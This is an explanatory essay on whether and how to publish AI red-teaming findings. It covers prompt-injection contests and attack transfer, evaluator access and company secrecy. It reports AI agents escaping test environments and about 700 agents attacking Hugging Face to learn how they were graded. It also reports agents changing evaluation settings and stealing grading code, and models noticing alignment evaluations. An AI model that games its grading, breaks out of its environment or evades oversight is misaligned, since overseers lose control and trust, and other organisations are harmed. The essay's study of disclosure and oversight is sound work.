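The best evidence on whether attacks transfer comes from public contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents, for instance by making an email assistant act against its user without the user noticing. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Some attacks worked on every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

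The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked 0% of the time on Opus and 1% on the next most robust model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, helped with the analysis. Its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights that attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

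These percentages may be somewhat too high, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. They also knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker normally would. Still, an attack that works on the safest model is likely to work on its competitors too, so the relevant time for disclosure is how long the slowest affected developer takes to fix it.

With this in mind, Dziemian and colleagues chose to publish 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model, meaning one whose developer doesn't let people download it. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and sent the full set to the UK and US government institutes. This protects the customers of closed models, but the 95 attacks did work on Qwen, and its users may be running copies that no developer can repair. A company with a weak closed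 model also doesn't receive the attacks that beat a stronger rival's model, which are the most likely to work on its own. It can, however, ask the organisers to test its model against the full set to learn how vulnerable it is.

#### Some copies and some knowledge can't be recalled

Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), people can keep copies indefinitely. Sinha and colleagues note that the developer can't repair a flaw in those copies. It can release a better version, but anyone who wants to misuse the old one has no reason to upgrade. T therefore has no end in the calculation, and publishing a working attack can only raise the number of attacks on old copies. A general warning is still useful, because a business that runs the model can switch to another one or add a separate filter.

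Other findings mainly describe what somebody could learn from the model, rather than a fault in it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of viruses that are very hard to vaccinate against. Research on how to make one may help an attacker without giving doctors anything they can use. They accept that the balance could favour publication if researchers could develop a treatment in reasonable time. Nuclear weapons are a clearer case, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. If a red team gets a model to produce similar instructions and the transcript is published, the developer can repair the model, but readers will still have the instructions.

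Their warning therefore applies to released weights and dangerous knowledge, and partly to methods of bypassing safeguards. It applies least to faults in a hosted product that the developer knows how to fix, and for those faults the software studies are a reasonable guide.

### What published attacks have done for defenders

An earlier, larger Gray Swan contest ran in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers selected 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly all of the 44 scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers planned to publish the test scenarios but keep the attack set private, to prevent misuse and to stop developers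 from tuning their models to it.

Developers find the contests useful enough that several sponsor and enter them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the hijacking contest through August 2026 and says that Reflection, Beam's developer, is co-sponsoring a follow-up with other companies. It is harder to show that the data made models safer. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But contestants had written some of those attacks to beat the older model and none to beat the newer one, which makes the improvement look larger. Google may also have made the newer model more robust without using contest data.

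A fixed collection of attacks also loses value quickly. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which new attacks easily defeated defences against which older attacks had a reported success rate of 0%. This weakens the case for publishing a large archive of working prompts as a lasting aid to defenders. An old archive is probably also less useful to attackers against updated models, but it may remain useful against weights downloaded years ago.

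The contests also give some idea of how much effort a published attack saves. Contestants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus, a success rate of 0.5%, and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping an attack secret therefore does little to protect a weak model, because attackers can soon find another one that works. Secrecy does more to protect a strong model, although contestants also kept beating strong models at a fairly steady rate for as long as they tried. Less skilled attackers would need more attempts, so they would gain more from a ready-made prompt.

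None of these AI studies followed what happened outside the tests after publication, so they don't show how many criminals copied a published attack or whether developers fixed published flaws faster than secret ones. Real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*), so we can't assume that criminals use whatever researchers publish. Developers could supply much of the missing evidence from their own logs by counting how often people used a particular attack in the month before and the month after its publication. That would give r for AI, as the decoy computers did for software.

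### When AI systems find the flaws

AI systems are shortening the time before somebody else rediscovers a secret flaw. The clearest evidence comes from Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) said in April that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to adopt a fix. A participant in *Documentation*, a discussion on the Linux mailing list in May, described about one duplicate report a day. He had also asked an AI model on his own computer to look for a certain class of bug, and it found a recently published one without any hint.

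Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public, in a message that Peisach (2026) quotes in the same discussion. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat bugs they found with the help of AI as public. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote that maintainers of the software that translates internet names into addresses seemed to agree. Secrecy also creates unnecessary work. Because people can't see what others have already sent to a private list, maintainers spend their time directing them to fixes made weeks earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*).

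These duplicates came from people who chose to report what they found. Attackers don't report, so more people may know about a flaw than report it. But rediscovery is probably slower for closed AI models than for Linux. Anyone can read the Linux source code, whereas outsiders have to probe a closed model through prompts, and its developer can watch for this and close accounts.

AI can also turn a published hint into a working attack sooner. Even in 2003, attackers seem to have learned from patches, and an AI system can read a patch or a vague warning much faster than a person can. In the original example, if AI helps attackers rediscover the secret flaw, so that they use it three times a day instead of once, secrecy leads to 270 attacks over 90 days. Publication at five attacks a day then leads to fewer attacks if the fix comes in under 54 days, up from 18. But if AI also triples the rate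 after publication, to 15 a day, the limit returns to 18 days.

Better AI favours a quick fix whether flaws are disclosed or kept secret, so it doesn't automatically favour openness. It makes long periods of secrecy harder to defend unless the flaw is unusually difficult to find, but it also strengthens the case for keeping the working attack private even when the flaw is public. The Linux rules partly reflect this. When a bug goes through the ordinary public channels but could still harm some users, people may publish only the fix, not an exploit.

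The flood of reports may make immediate publication more dangerous in another way. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect on attacks when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers choose times when defenders are busy. If AI keeps every security team permanently busy, software studies from calmer years may understate the harm of publishing before a fix.

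### Sorting findings by danger

Whether publishing helps attackers more than defenders depends on the finding. The studies above covered software flaws and ways around AI safeguards, so the other rows in this table are based more on reasoning than on data.

| Finding | Extra attacks from publication | Effect on the time it stays open | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs | Few, because ordinary use already causes the harm | Public pressure may shorten it | Everything, including test prompts |
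| Privacy leaks | Many, if readers can repeat the leak | A fix stops new leaks but can't recall copied data | A prompt warning; the method after a fix; never the personal data |
| Ways round safeguards | Many, if the attack works on other models | Shorter for hosted models, no change for downloaded copies | The type of weakness and success rates; working prompts rarely |
| Cyber flaws | A surge soon after publication | Shorter if a patch exists and people install it | The flaw, after a fix or a short deadline |
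| Biological knowledge | Perhaps very few, but one could be catastrophic | Little effect, because the knowledge has no patch | That the problem exists and how large it is; never the answers |

Biased outputs are the easiest case. Suppose a bank's model unfairly rejects 200 loan applicants a day. This happens without an attacker, and publishing the evidence would not make the bank reject more people. If publication led the bank to fix the model on day 60 instead of day 90, it would spare 6,000 applicants. Readers also need the test prompts to check the claim and test other banks' models. Prompts that make a model produce large amounts of hateful text are an exception, and should be treated as ways to bypass safeguards.

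A privacy leak requires more care because the people it exposes can't undo it. They may need to know immediately, for example so they can change a password. The developer can block the prompt that extracts their details, but if the model learned those details in training, another prompt may still extract them. In that case, someone should check that differently worded prompts fail too before the method is published.

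The risk of publishing a way round a safeguard depends mostly on what the safeguard protects and which other models share the weakness. The bookshop could publish its quiz request with little risk even before the fix, since the worst result is a spoiled novel. But if the same form of request made other companies' models help with fraud, publishing it would show people how to misuse those models. A red team should therefore test an attack on several models before deciding that it is safe to publish. Attacks on the most robust models transfer best, so those findings need the most caution, although the developer may be tempted to publish them first once its own product is safe.

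The evidence from software applies best to cyber flaws when a patch can reach users within weeks. AI systems are rediscovering flaws in days, so a 90-day delay may already be too long for a bug that is easy to find. Withholding the technical details for longer is justified for the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, because they are slow to fix and seem to have been hard to find, as long as the warning to upgrade goes out immediately.

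Counting attacks is least helpful when the findings involve biological knowledge, because severity matters more than frequency there. If publishing a set of answers raised the chance of a deliberate outbreak that killed a million people by one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths would rise by 100. Fixing one chatbot a few weeks sooner would rarely save that many lives, and the developer can fix it without the public seeing the answers.

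## Whether those who control findings withhold too much

Sorting findings by danger works only if the people who hold them sort honestly and don't hide results that are merely embarrassing, expensive or politically awkward. Outsiders can't count findings they don't know about, so most of the evidence comes from cases where someone leaked a report, an evaluator described its restrictions, or a dispute became public. These cases don't show how often holders abuse their position, but they show what some holders withheld, what reasons they gave and how much anyone else could check.

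OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed some of the most serious findings of 2026: research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In the Science article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives the companies credit for reporting this, but writes that nobody outside the labs had any way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

### Government tests in the United States and Britain

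In October 2024 the US standards agency NIST held a red-teaming exercise in which participants found 139 ways to make AI systems misbehave. WIRED revealed in August 2025 that NIST had not published the report on the exercise. WIRED's anonymous sources said the report was one of several AI documents the agency withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

Security could have justified withholding the attacks, but WIRED reported that the document also criticised NIST's own guidance because testers had found some of its risk categories too vague to use. That criticism wouldn't help an attacker, and anyone planning tests around the guidance would have wanted to read it. A participant and the organisers later described the exercise publicly, so some of the lessons came out, though without NIST's authority behind them. If WIRED's sources were right about the motive, the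 agency withheld this material for a reason unrelated to safety.

The US government has since become secretive about its testing rules too. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Companies have a lot at stake, since in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare called the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

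Officials have good reasons to hide the test questions, since developers could train on them and some questions might reveal what the government knows about foreign weapons. Neither reason justifies hiding the procedure, such as who runs the tests, what result would delay a release and whether a company can appeal. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies with the same results alike.

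Britain publishes more. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is, so the public isn't its main audience. Yet in December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier model had never succeeded. The median cost of a run with the stronger model was $168. The institute also disclosed that the test was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

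Readers need those details to interpret the result, and none of them would help anyone break into a network. The setup error is the most telling, because a tester worried about its reputation would have preferred to omit it. The institute also reported that month that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That makes good behaviour in such tests, including the institute's own, less reassuring.

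The British reports show that a government can publish alarming results in useful detail. But the institute chooses what to release, and outsiders don't know how much it withholds, so they can't tell from the reports whether it publishes everything it safely could.

### METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

A private evaluator usually sees only what a company agrees to show it. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, and its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. Anyone could download the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so METR didn't need permission to test them or publish the results.

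Evaluators have to negotiate for access to closed models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

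METR says its three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 covered only a subset of the company's monitoring systems, but the public account still included unflattering findings, such as the gap described earlier. Anthropic has continued to allow bad news to be published. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that a more recent METR assessment, about how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its model development, alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. A company that used its control only to protect its image would have tried to stop both reports. However, neither report covers the systems METR didn't see.

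The investigation at OpenAI covered a more urgent matter, the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation they were taking.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research carried out the six-day investigation, and METR took no payment. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's opening statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

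The limits on the investigation's scope kept far more from the public than the redactions did, since a company doesn't need to redact what it doesn't let evaluators examine. The team mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs were all out of scope. The later break-in was arguably as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, five agents ran commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

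The team also couldn't question HPIM, the internal model most involved in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI had an obvious safety reason to block access to a model that had just attacked another company, but it also had a commercial reason to keep outsiders away from an unreleased model. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

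In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. One complained that the investigators could answer only seven set questions, which didn't include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Another objected to calling the investigation independent, since OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. Others quoted details that favour the company. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice to make up for gaps in the data, and it supplied AI use worth about $400,000 at its normal prices.

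The short visits also limited how much of the transcripts the investigators could read themselves. They relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to do the reading, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One AI-written summary failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators caught this error and found no specific evidence that it was intentional, but they might have missed other errors.

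So METR's statement about redactions, though valuable, covers only the part of the affair that OpenAI agreed to open to review. None of this proves that OpenAI hid a damaging finding.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling such information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

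The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and NPR confirms that he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

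OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief evaluators can still tell them something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To tell, an outsider would need to know what information was shared, whether the rules allowed it, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by others. The company has a fair reason not to publish confidential material to prove that somebody leaked it, but it could show the evidence to an independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusion.

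The dismissals may affect future evaluations, whoever was right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the case had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely about safety. An employee who doesn't know what they may share has a good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. But if a company couldn't punish real leaks, it would probably share less with both its employees and its evaluators. Clear written rules about what a contact may share would help with both problems.

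### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company set out four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, which included time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

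| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Two reports with methods, conclusions, limits and the questions it couldn't assess |
| Goodfire, which studies how models work internally | Training runs, to find and correct problems | Lessons as the work continues, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
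| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A report on released models only |

These terms give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI allowed before. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI described arrangements in which outside red-teamers needed its approval to publish results and it had the final say on its system cards. Transluce now controls the text of its own report. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request the removal of a finding just because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds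 Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms at length.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of what a company can still withhold. OpenAI will see the report before release and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost everything, since the purpose of working inside a company is to see what isn't public. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

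The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. Under these terms, Transluce could not have published what METR published in August about HPIM, which was an internal model. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in not revealing unreleased products to competitors, but the ban lasts until a model is released, and some internal models never are, so it could be permanent. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and internal use, which makes the restriction harder to justify.

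The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there too. Committee members will therefore be able to see what OpenAI removed and ask managers why, but they are part of the organisation under review. A short public statement from the committee on whether the removals were justified would make this safeguard much more useful to outsiders.

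Apollo also may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report by declining to confirm it, if Apollo can't establish it another way. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

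Apollo Research considers that right to explain the conditions it works under essential. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and says that six people will work within OpenAI for four months with limited access. Transluce has a similar right and plans to report what additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This addresses the main weakness of the Hugging Face investigation, because a narrow scope misleads readers much less when they know who imposed it.

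Critics mainly object that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

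OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they can get official statements about things they learn informally through a set process. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* argued that outside assessors help protect the company from "self-confirmation".

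The critics are right that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce, which signed one of them, states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics, though he welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a separate commitment under an agreement with the White House, which he finds plausible.

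The restrictions may also leave the assessments inconclusive. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need employee-level access because some of the worst risks arise long before a model's release and depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo accepted less access two months later, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. If Apollo finds no sign of sabotage, readers will need to know whether it could look where sabotage would occur.

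### What happens after evaluators publish

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared shortly after the companies' promises of access and discusses how to ensure that the results are useful. Evaluators produce evidence about safety when they run a test that could have gone badly for the company, and readers can rely on the result only if they know enough about the test to see that this was possible. Apollo Research had three days to test OpenAI's Astra model and concluded that its results were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. If Apollo had not said so, many readers would have been reassured simply because it had tested the model.

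Even good evidence achieves little if companies ignore it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for signs that companies act on it. Stephen Casper and three colleagues, based there and elsewhere, collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

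The team then searched for company responses to the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. It counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access limit, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk. The team found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). It also found that 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

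Companies may have acted on some of the 154 serious findings (86%) that they appear to have ignored. A developer that fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would look the same in these figures as one that did nothing. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The study doesn't show how close that is to the true share. It also covers only published reports, so it can't be used to judge whether companies respond better or worse to findings that evaluators deliver in private.

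The figures do support a narrower criticism of companies' silence about whether they changed a safeguard in response to a particular report. A company can usually announce such a change without revealing the attack, so security can't explain most of the silence. Fear of lawsuits might explain it, and companies may also see no benefit in crediting their critics. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and verifying the repairs could make companies more consistent.

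### Telling justified secrecy from self-serving secrecy

An organization's stated reason for withholding a finding is a poor guide to whether the secrecy is justified, because it can cite "security" or "confidentiality" for almost any finding. A better test is what a hostile reader or a competitor could do with the withheld material. An attacker could use a working attack on a hospital's software, but nobody could use the fact that NIST's risk categories were vague, or the dates of a break-in that a company has already disclosed. Secrecy is self-serving if the only likely effect of publication is that people would think less of the organization.

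Many findings mix harmful details with harmless ones, and holders withhold too much if they remove more than they have to. NIST kept back a whole report, whereas the British institute published the success rate, cost and conditions of its cyber test, so readers could judge the danger without learning how to repeat the attack.

Secrecy should also have a time limit, even when it is justified. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce would be easier to defend if it allowed results about an internal model to be published after a year, whether or not OpenAI had released the model.

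What evaluators choose to report also matters. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes general reporting principles for developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers, so that readers can interpret and compare their results. If every report stated what access its evaluators requested and what they received, readers could see which companies refused more than their rivals. Evaluators who want to keep their access may not volunteer this information, so the agreement should require them to report refusals.

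The most direct check would be to compare how often a holder of findings publishes reassuring ones and worrying ones. Suppose a developer has 20 reassuring findings and 20 worrying ones, none of which contain attack details or trade secrets. If it publishes 18 of the reassuring findings (90%) and 6 of the worrying ones (30%), concerns about helping attackers or rivals can't explain the difference.

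Only someone who can see all 40 findings could make that comparison, so a developer's public reports aren't enough. The Safety and Security Committee or an evaluator with broad access could make it and publish the two percentages without disclosing any of the findings. The public doesn't have these figures for OpenAI, Anthropic or either government.

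## Who sits on the red team and how that shapes the findings

Testers see a finding first, before a developer can redact it or an evaluator can report it. They also decide what to look for, and rules about who can see results don't help with a flaw that nobody looked for. In the earlier example, one tester thought to ask the bookshop's chatbot for a reading-group quiz, and that was how the bookshop learned that the chatbot gave away endings. Three programmers who had never been to a reading group might have tested it for the same two days and reported that it was safe.

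### Five kinds of tester

Developers red-team their systems using their own staff, invited experts, paid crowdworkers, volunteers at public events, and AI systems that attack other AI systems. Many exercises combine several of these.

| Tester | Access, time and pay | Tends to find | Tends to miss | What testers may say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Early versions and internal documents; continuing work for a salary | Technical faults that depend on how the model was built | Problems that colleagues take for granted | What the employer allows |
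| Invited experts | Chosen versions for a limited time; usually a fee | Dangerous or wrong answers in their field | Problems outside it | What a confidentiality agreement allows |
| Paid crowds | A chat window and short tasks; low pay | A wide range of offensive text | Attacks that need time or special knowledge | Depends on the contract |
| Volunteers | Mostly finished products, for days or weeks; little or no pay | Failures in everyday use and in particular cultures | Problems outside the set tasks | Depends on the event; organisers sometimes publish the conversations |
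| AI systems | A programming interface at any hour; computing costs | Variations on known attacks, and flaws a computer can check | Harms that people have to judge | Whoever runs them decides |

Staff know the most about a model, which is both an advantage and a problem. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reports that testers who know too little about a system don't know where to start, while those who know it well grow complacent and look for familiar failures. Staff may also prefer not to embarrass their employer. In ordinary computer security, some organisations have taken weak machines offline before a test so that the red team couldn't break into them.

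Invited experts can notice errors that non-experts might miss. A doctor who also works on machine learning told Singh and colleagues that the exam questions often used to test medical AI don't reflect the practice of medicine, and that practising doctors know where a model is likely to fail. But experts may want to be invited back. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

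Paid crowds are cheap. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 cost about $1.50 per attack, not counting engineering and computing. Some of them took shortcuts to earn more. They asked the model for an insulting word for some group, starting with a certain letter, then changed the group and the letter and asked again. This produces many successful attacks but few new ones, so a high count from a paid crowd may reflect how the workers were paid more than how vulnerable the model is.

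Automated testing has changed the most. In 2022 DeepMind researchers had one language model write prompts to provoke another, while a third program flagged the offensive replies. They tried about ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's crowdworkers and found that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the training data. OpenAI later combined human and automated testing for its image generator DALL-E 3. Its testers found gaps in the safeguards, and the company used GPT-4 to expand their prompts into a larger test that it could repeat cheaply.

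In 2024 Anthropic warned that automated attacks might be less creative than human ones. By 2026 AI systems were doing much more of the work, including writing attacks, reading METR's evidence about the Hugging Face break-in, and finding a serious weakness in a proposed signature scheme. Anthropic's objection is now weak where a computer can check whether an attack worked. For example, an attack on a signature scheme either recovers the secret key or fails.

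It remains stronger where people have to judge the harm. No program can settle whether a joke insults the people it describes. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that language models associate words such as "Black" and "Muslim" with negative terms, and a model with that bias may flag harmless replies and pass harmful ones. People also have to check the machine's reported findings, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

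### Technical, subject and cultural expertise

Singh and colleagues carried out their study for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They interviewed 26 people who had organised or taken part in red-teaming, mostly in 2023, and observed three public events. Their interviewees described three kinds of expertise that a team needs.

Technical expertise means knowing how people build models and where models tend to break. One governance specialist complained that companies were recruiting testers with no relevant training, and asked why anyone should believe their results. Subject expertise comes from working in a field such as medicine or law. Cultural expertise comes from living in a particular place or community, and it lets testers ask about things others wouldn't know to ask about. A college student at DEF CON asked a model about her small home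 town in India and got only a general answer. At an event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, a model couldn't answer questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that disappeared under a reservoir.

A team can't include every culture or profession, and one interviewee asked how anyone could know that a group of experts had covered all the important issues. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners think a team needs, but they don't show that a team with all three kinds of expertise finds more problems.

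Many interviewees were more worried about what happens after testing. A security practitioner called red-teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for acting on the results. The companies that hired consultants rarely told them what had been fixed. One consultant learned that the developer might use his prompts to update its safety filters, but never found out whether it did.

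One alarming reply is not enough to justify a change, so staff have to look for similar failures, work out what they have in common, and measure how often they occur. Even then, retraining a large model costs millions of dollars, so the developer will usually adjust a filter or rewrite users' prompts before they reach the model. Rewriting prompts can create new problems. Developers have added varied demographic details to requests for images of people to counter stereotypes, and this approach led to the controversy over Google's Gemini drawing Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races.

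Participants in public red-teaming events usually test products that companies have already built and have no say in what gets built next. One student who attended DEF CON liked the idea of changing who has power over AI but worried that the companies were "just harvesting data". Others valued the event as education. Some students planned to work on AI when they went back to college, and a security specialist thought that people who had made a model say anything they wanted would trust it less.

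Education is a good enough reason to hold a red-teaming event, but a developer shouldn't then cite the event as evidence that its model is safe. Participating developers could promise beforehand to publish, within six months, how many of the reported flaws they confirmed and what they changed.

### Public exercises from DEF CON to Singapore

AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, three groups that promote public involvement in AI, organised the 2023 event at DEF CON. They scored it like a "capture the flag" contest, in which hackers earn points for each challenge they solve. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three more exercises that Humane Intelligence helped to run in 2024.

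| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested | What the organisers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | More than 2,200 people, including community college students | Models from eight developers, against 21 set tasks | A report and an open dataset of conversations, in 2024 |
| Online exercise with NIST's ARIA programme, September and October 2024 | 457 people enrolled; any adult living in the United States could join | Three language models: a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film and TV guide | A description of the design |
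| CAMLIS security conference, 24–26 October 2024 | Red teamers from among the 30 top scorers in the online exercise, in two teams | Office software from four companies, for six categories of risk | A description of the design |
| Singapore, late 2024 | People from nine countries, online and in person | Language models, for cultural and linguistic bias | A description of the method, and an evaluation report with results, in February 2025 |

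In the online exercise, people tried to get harmful food advice from the meal planner, nonsensical journeys from the travel adviser and spoilers from the film guide. The best scorers then went to the exercise at the CAMLIS conference, where they also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful to a red team. That exercise found 139 ways to make AI systems misbehave, and NIST held back the report on it.

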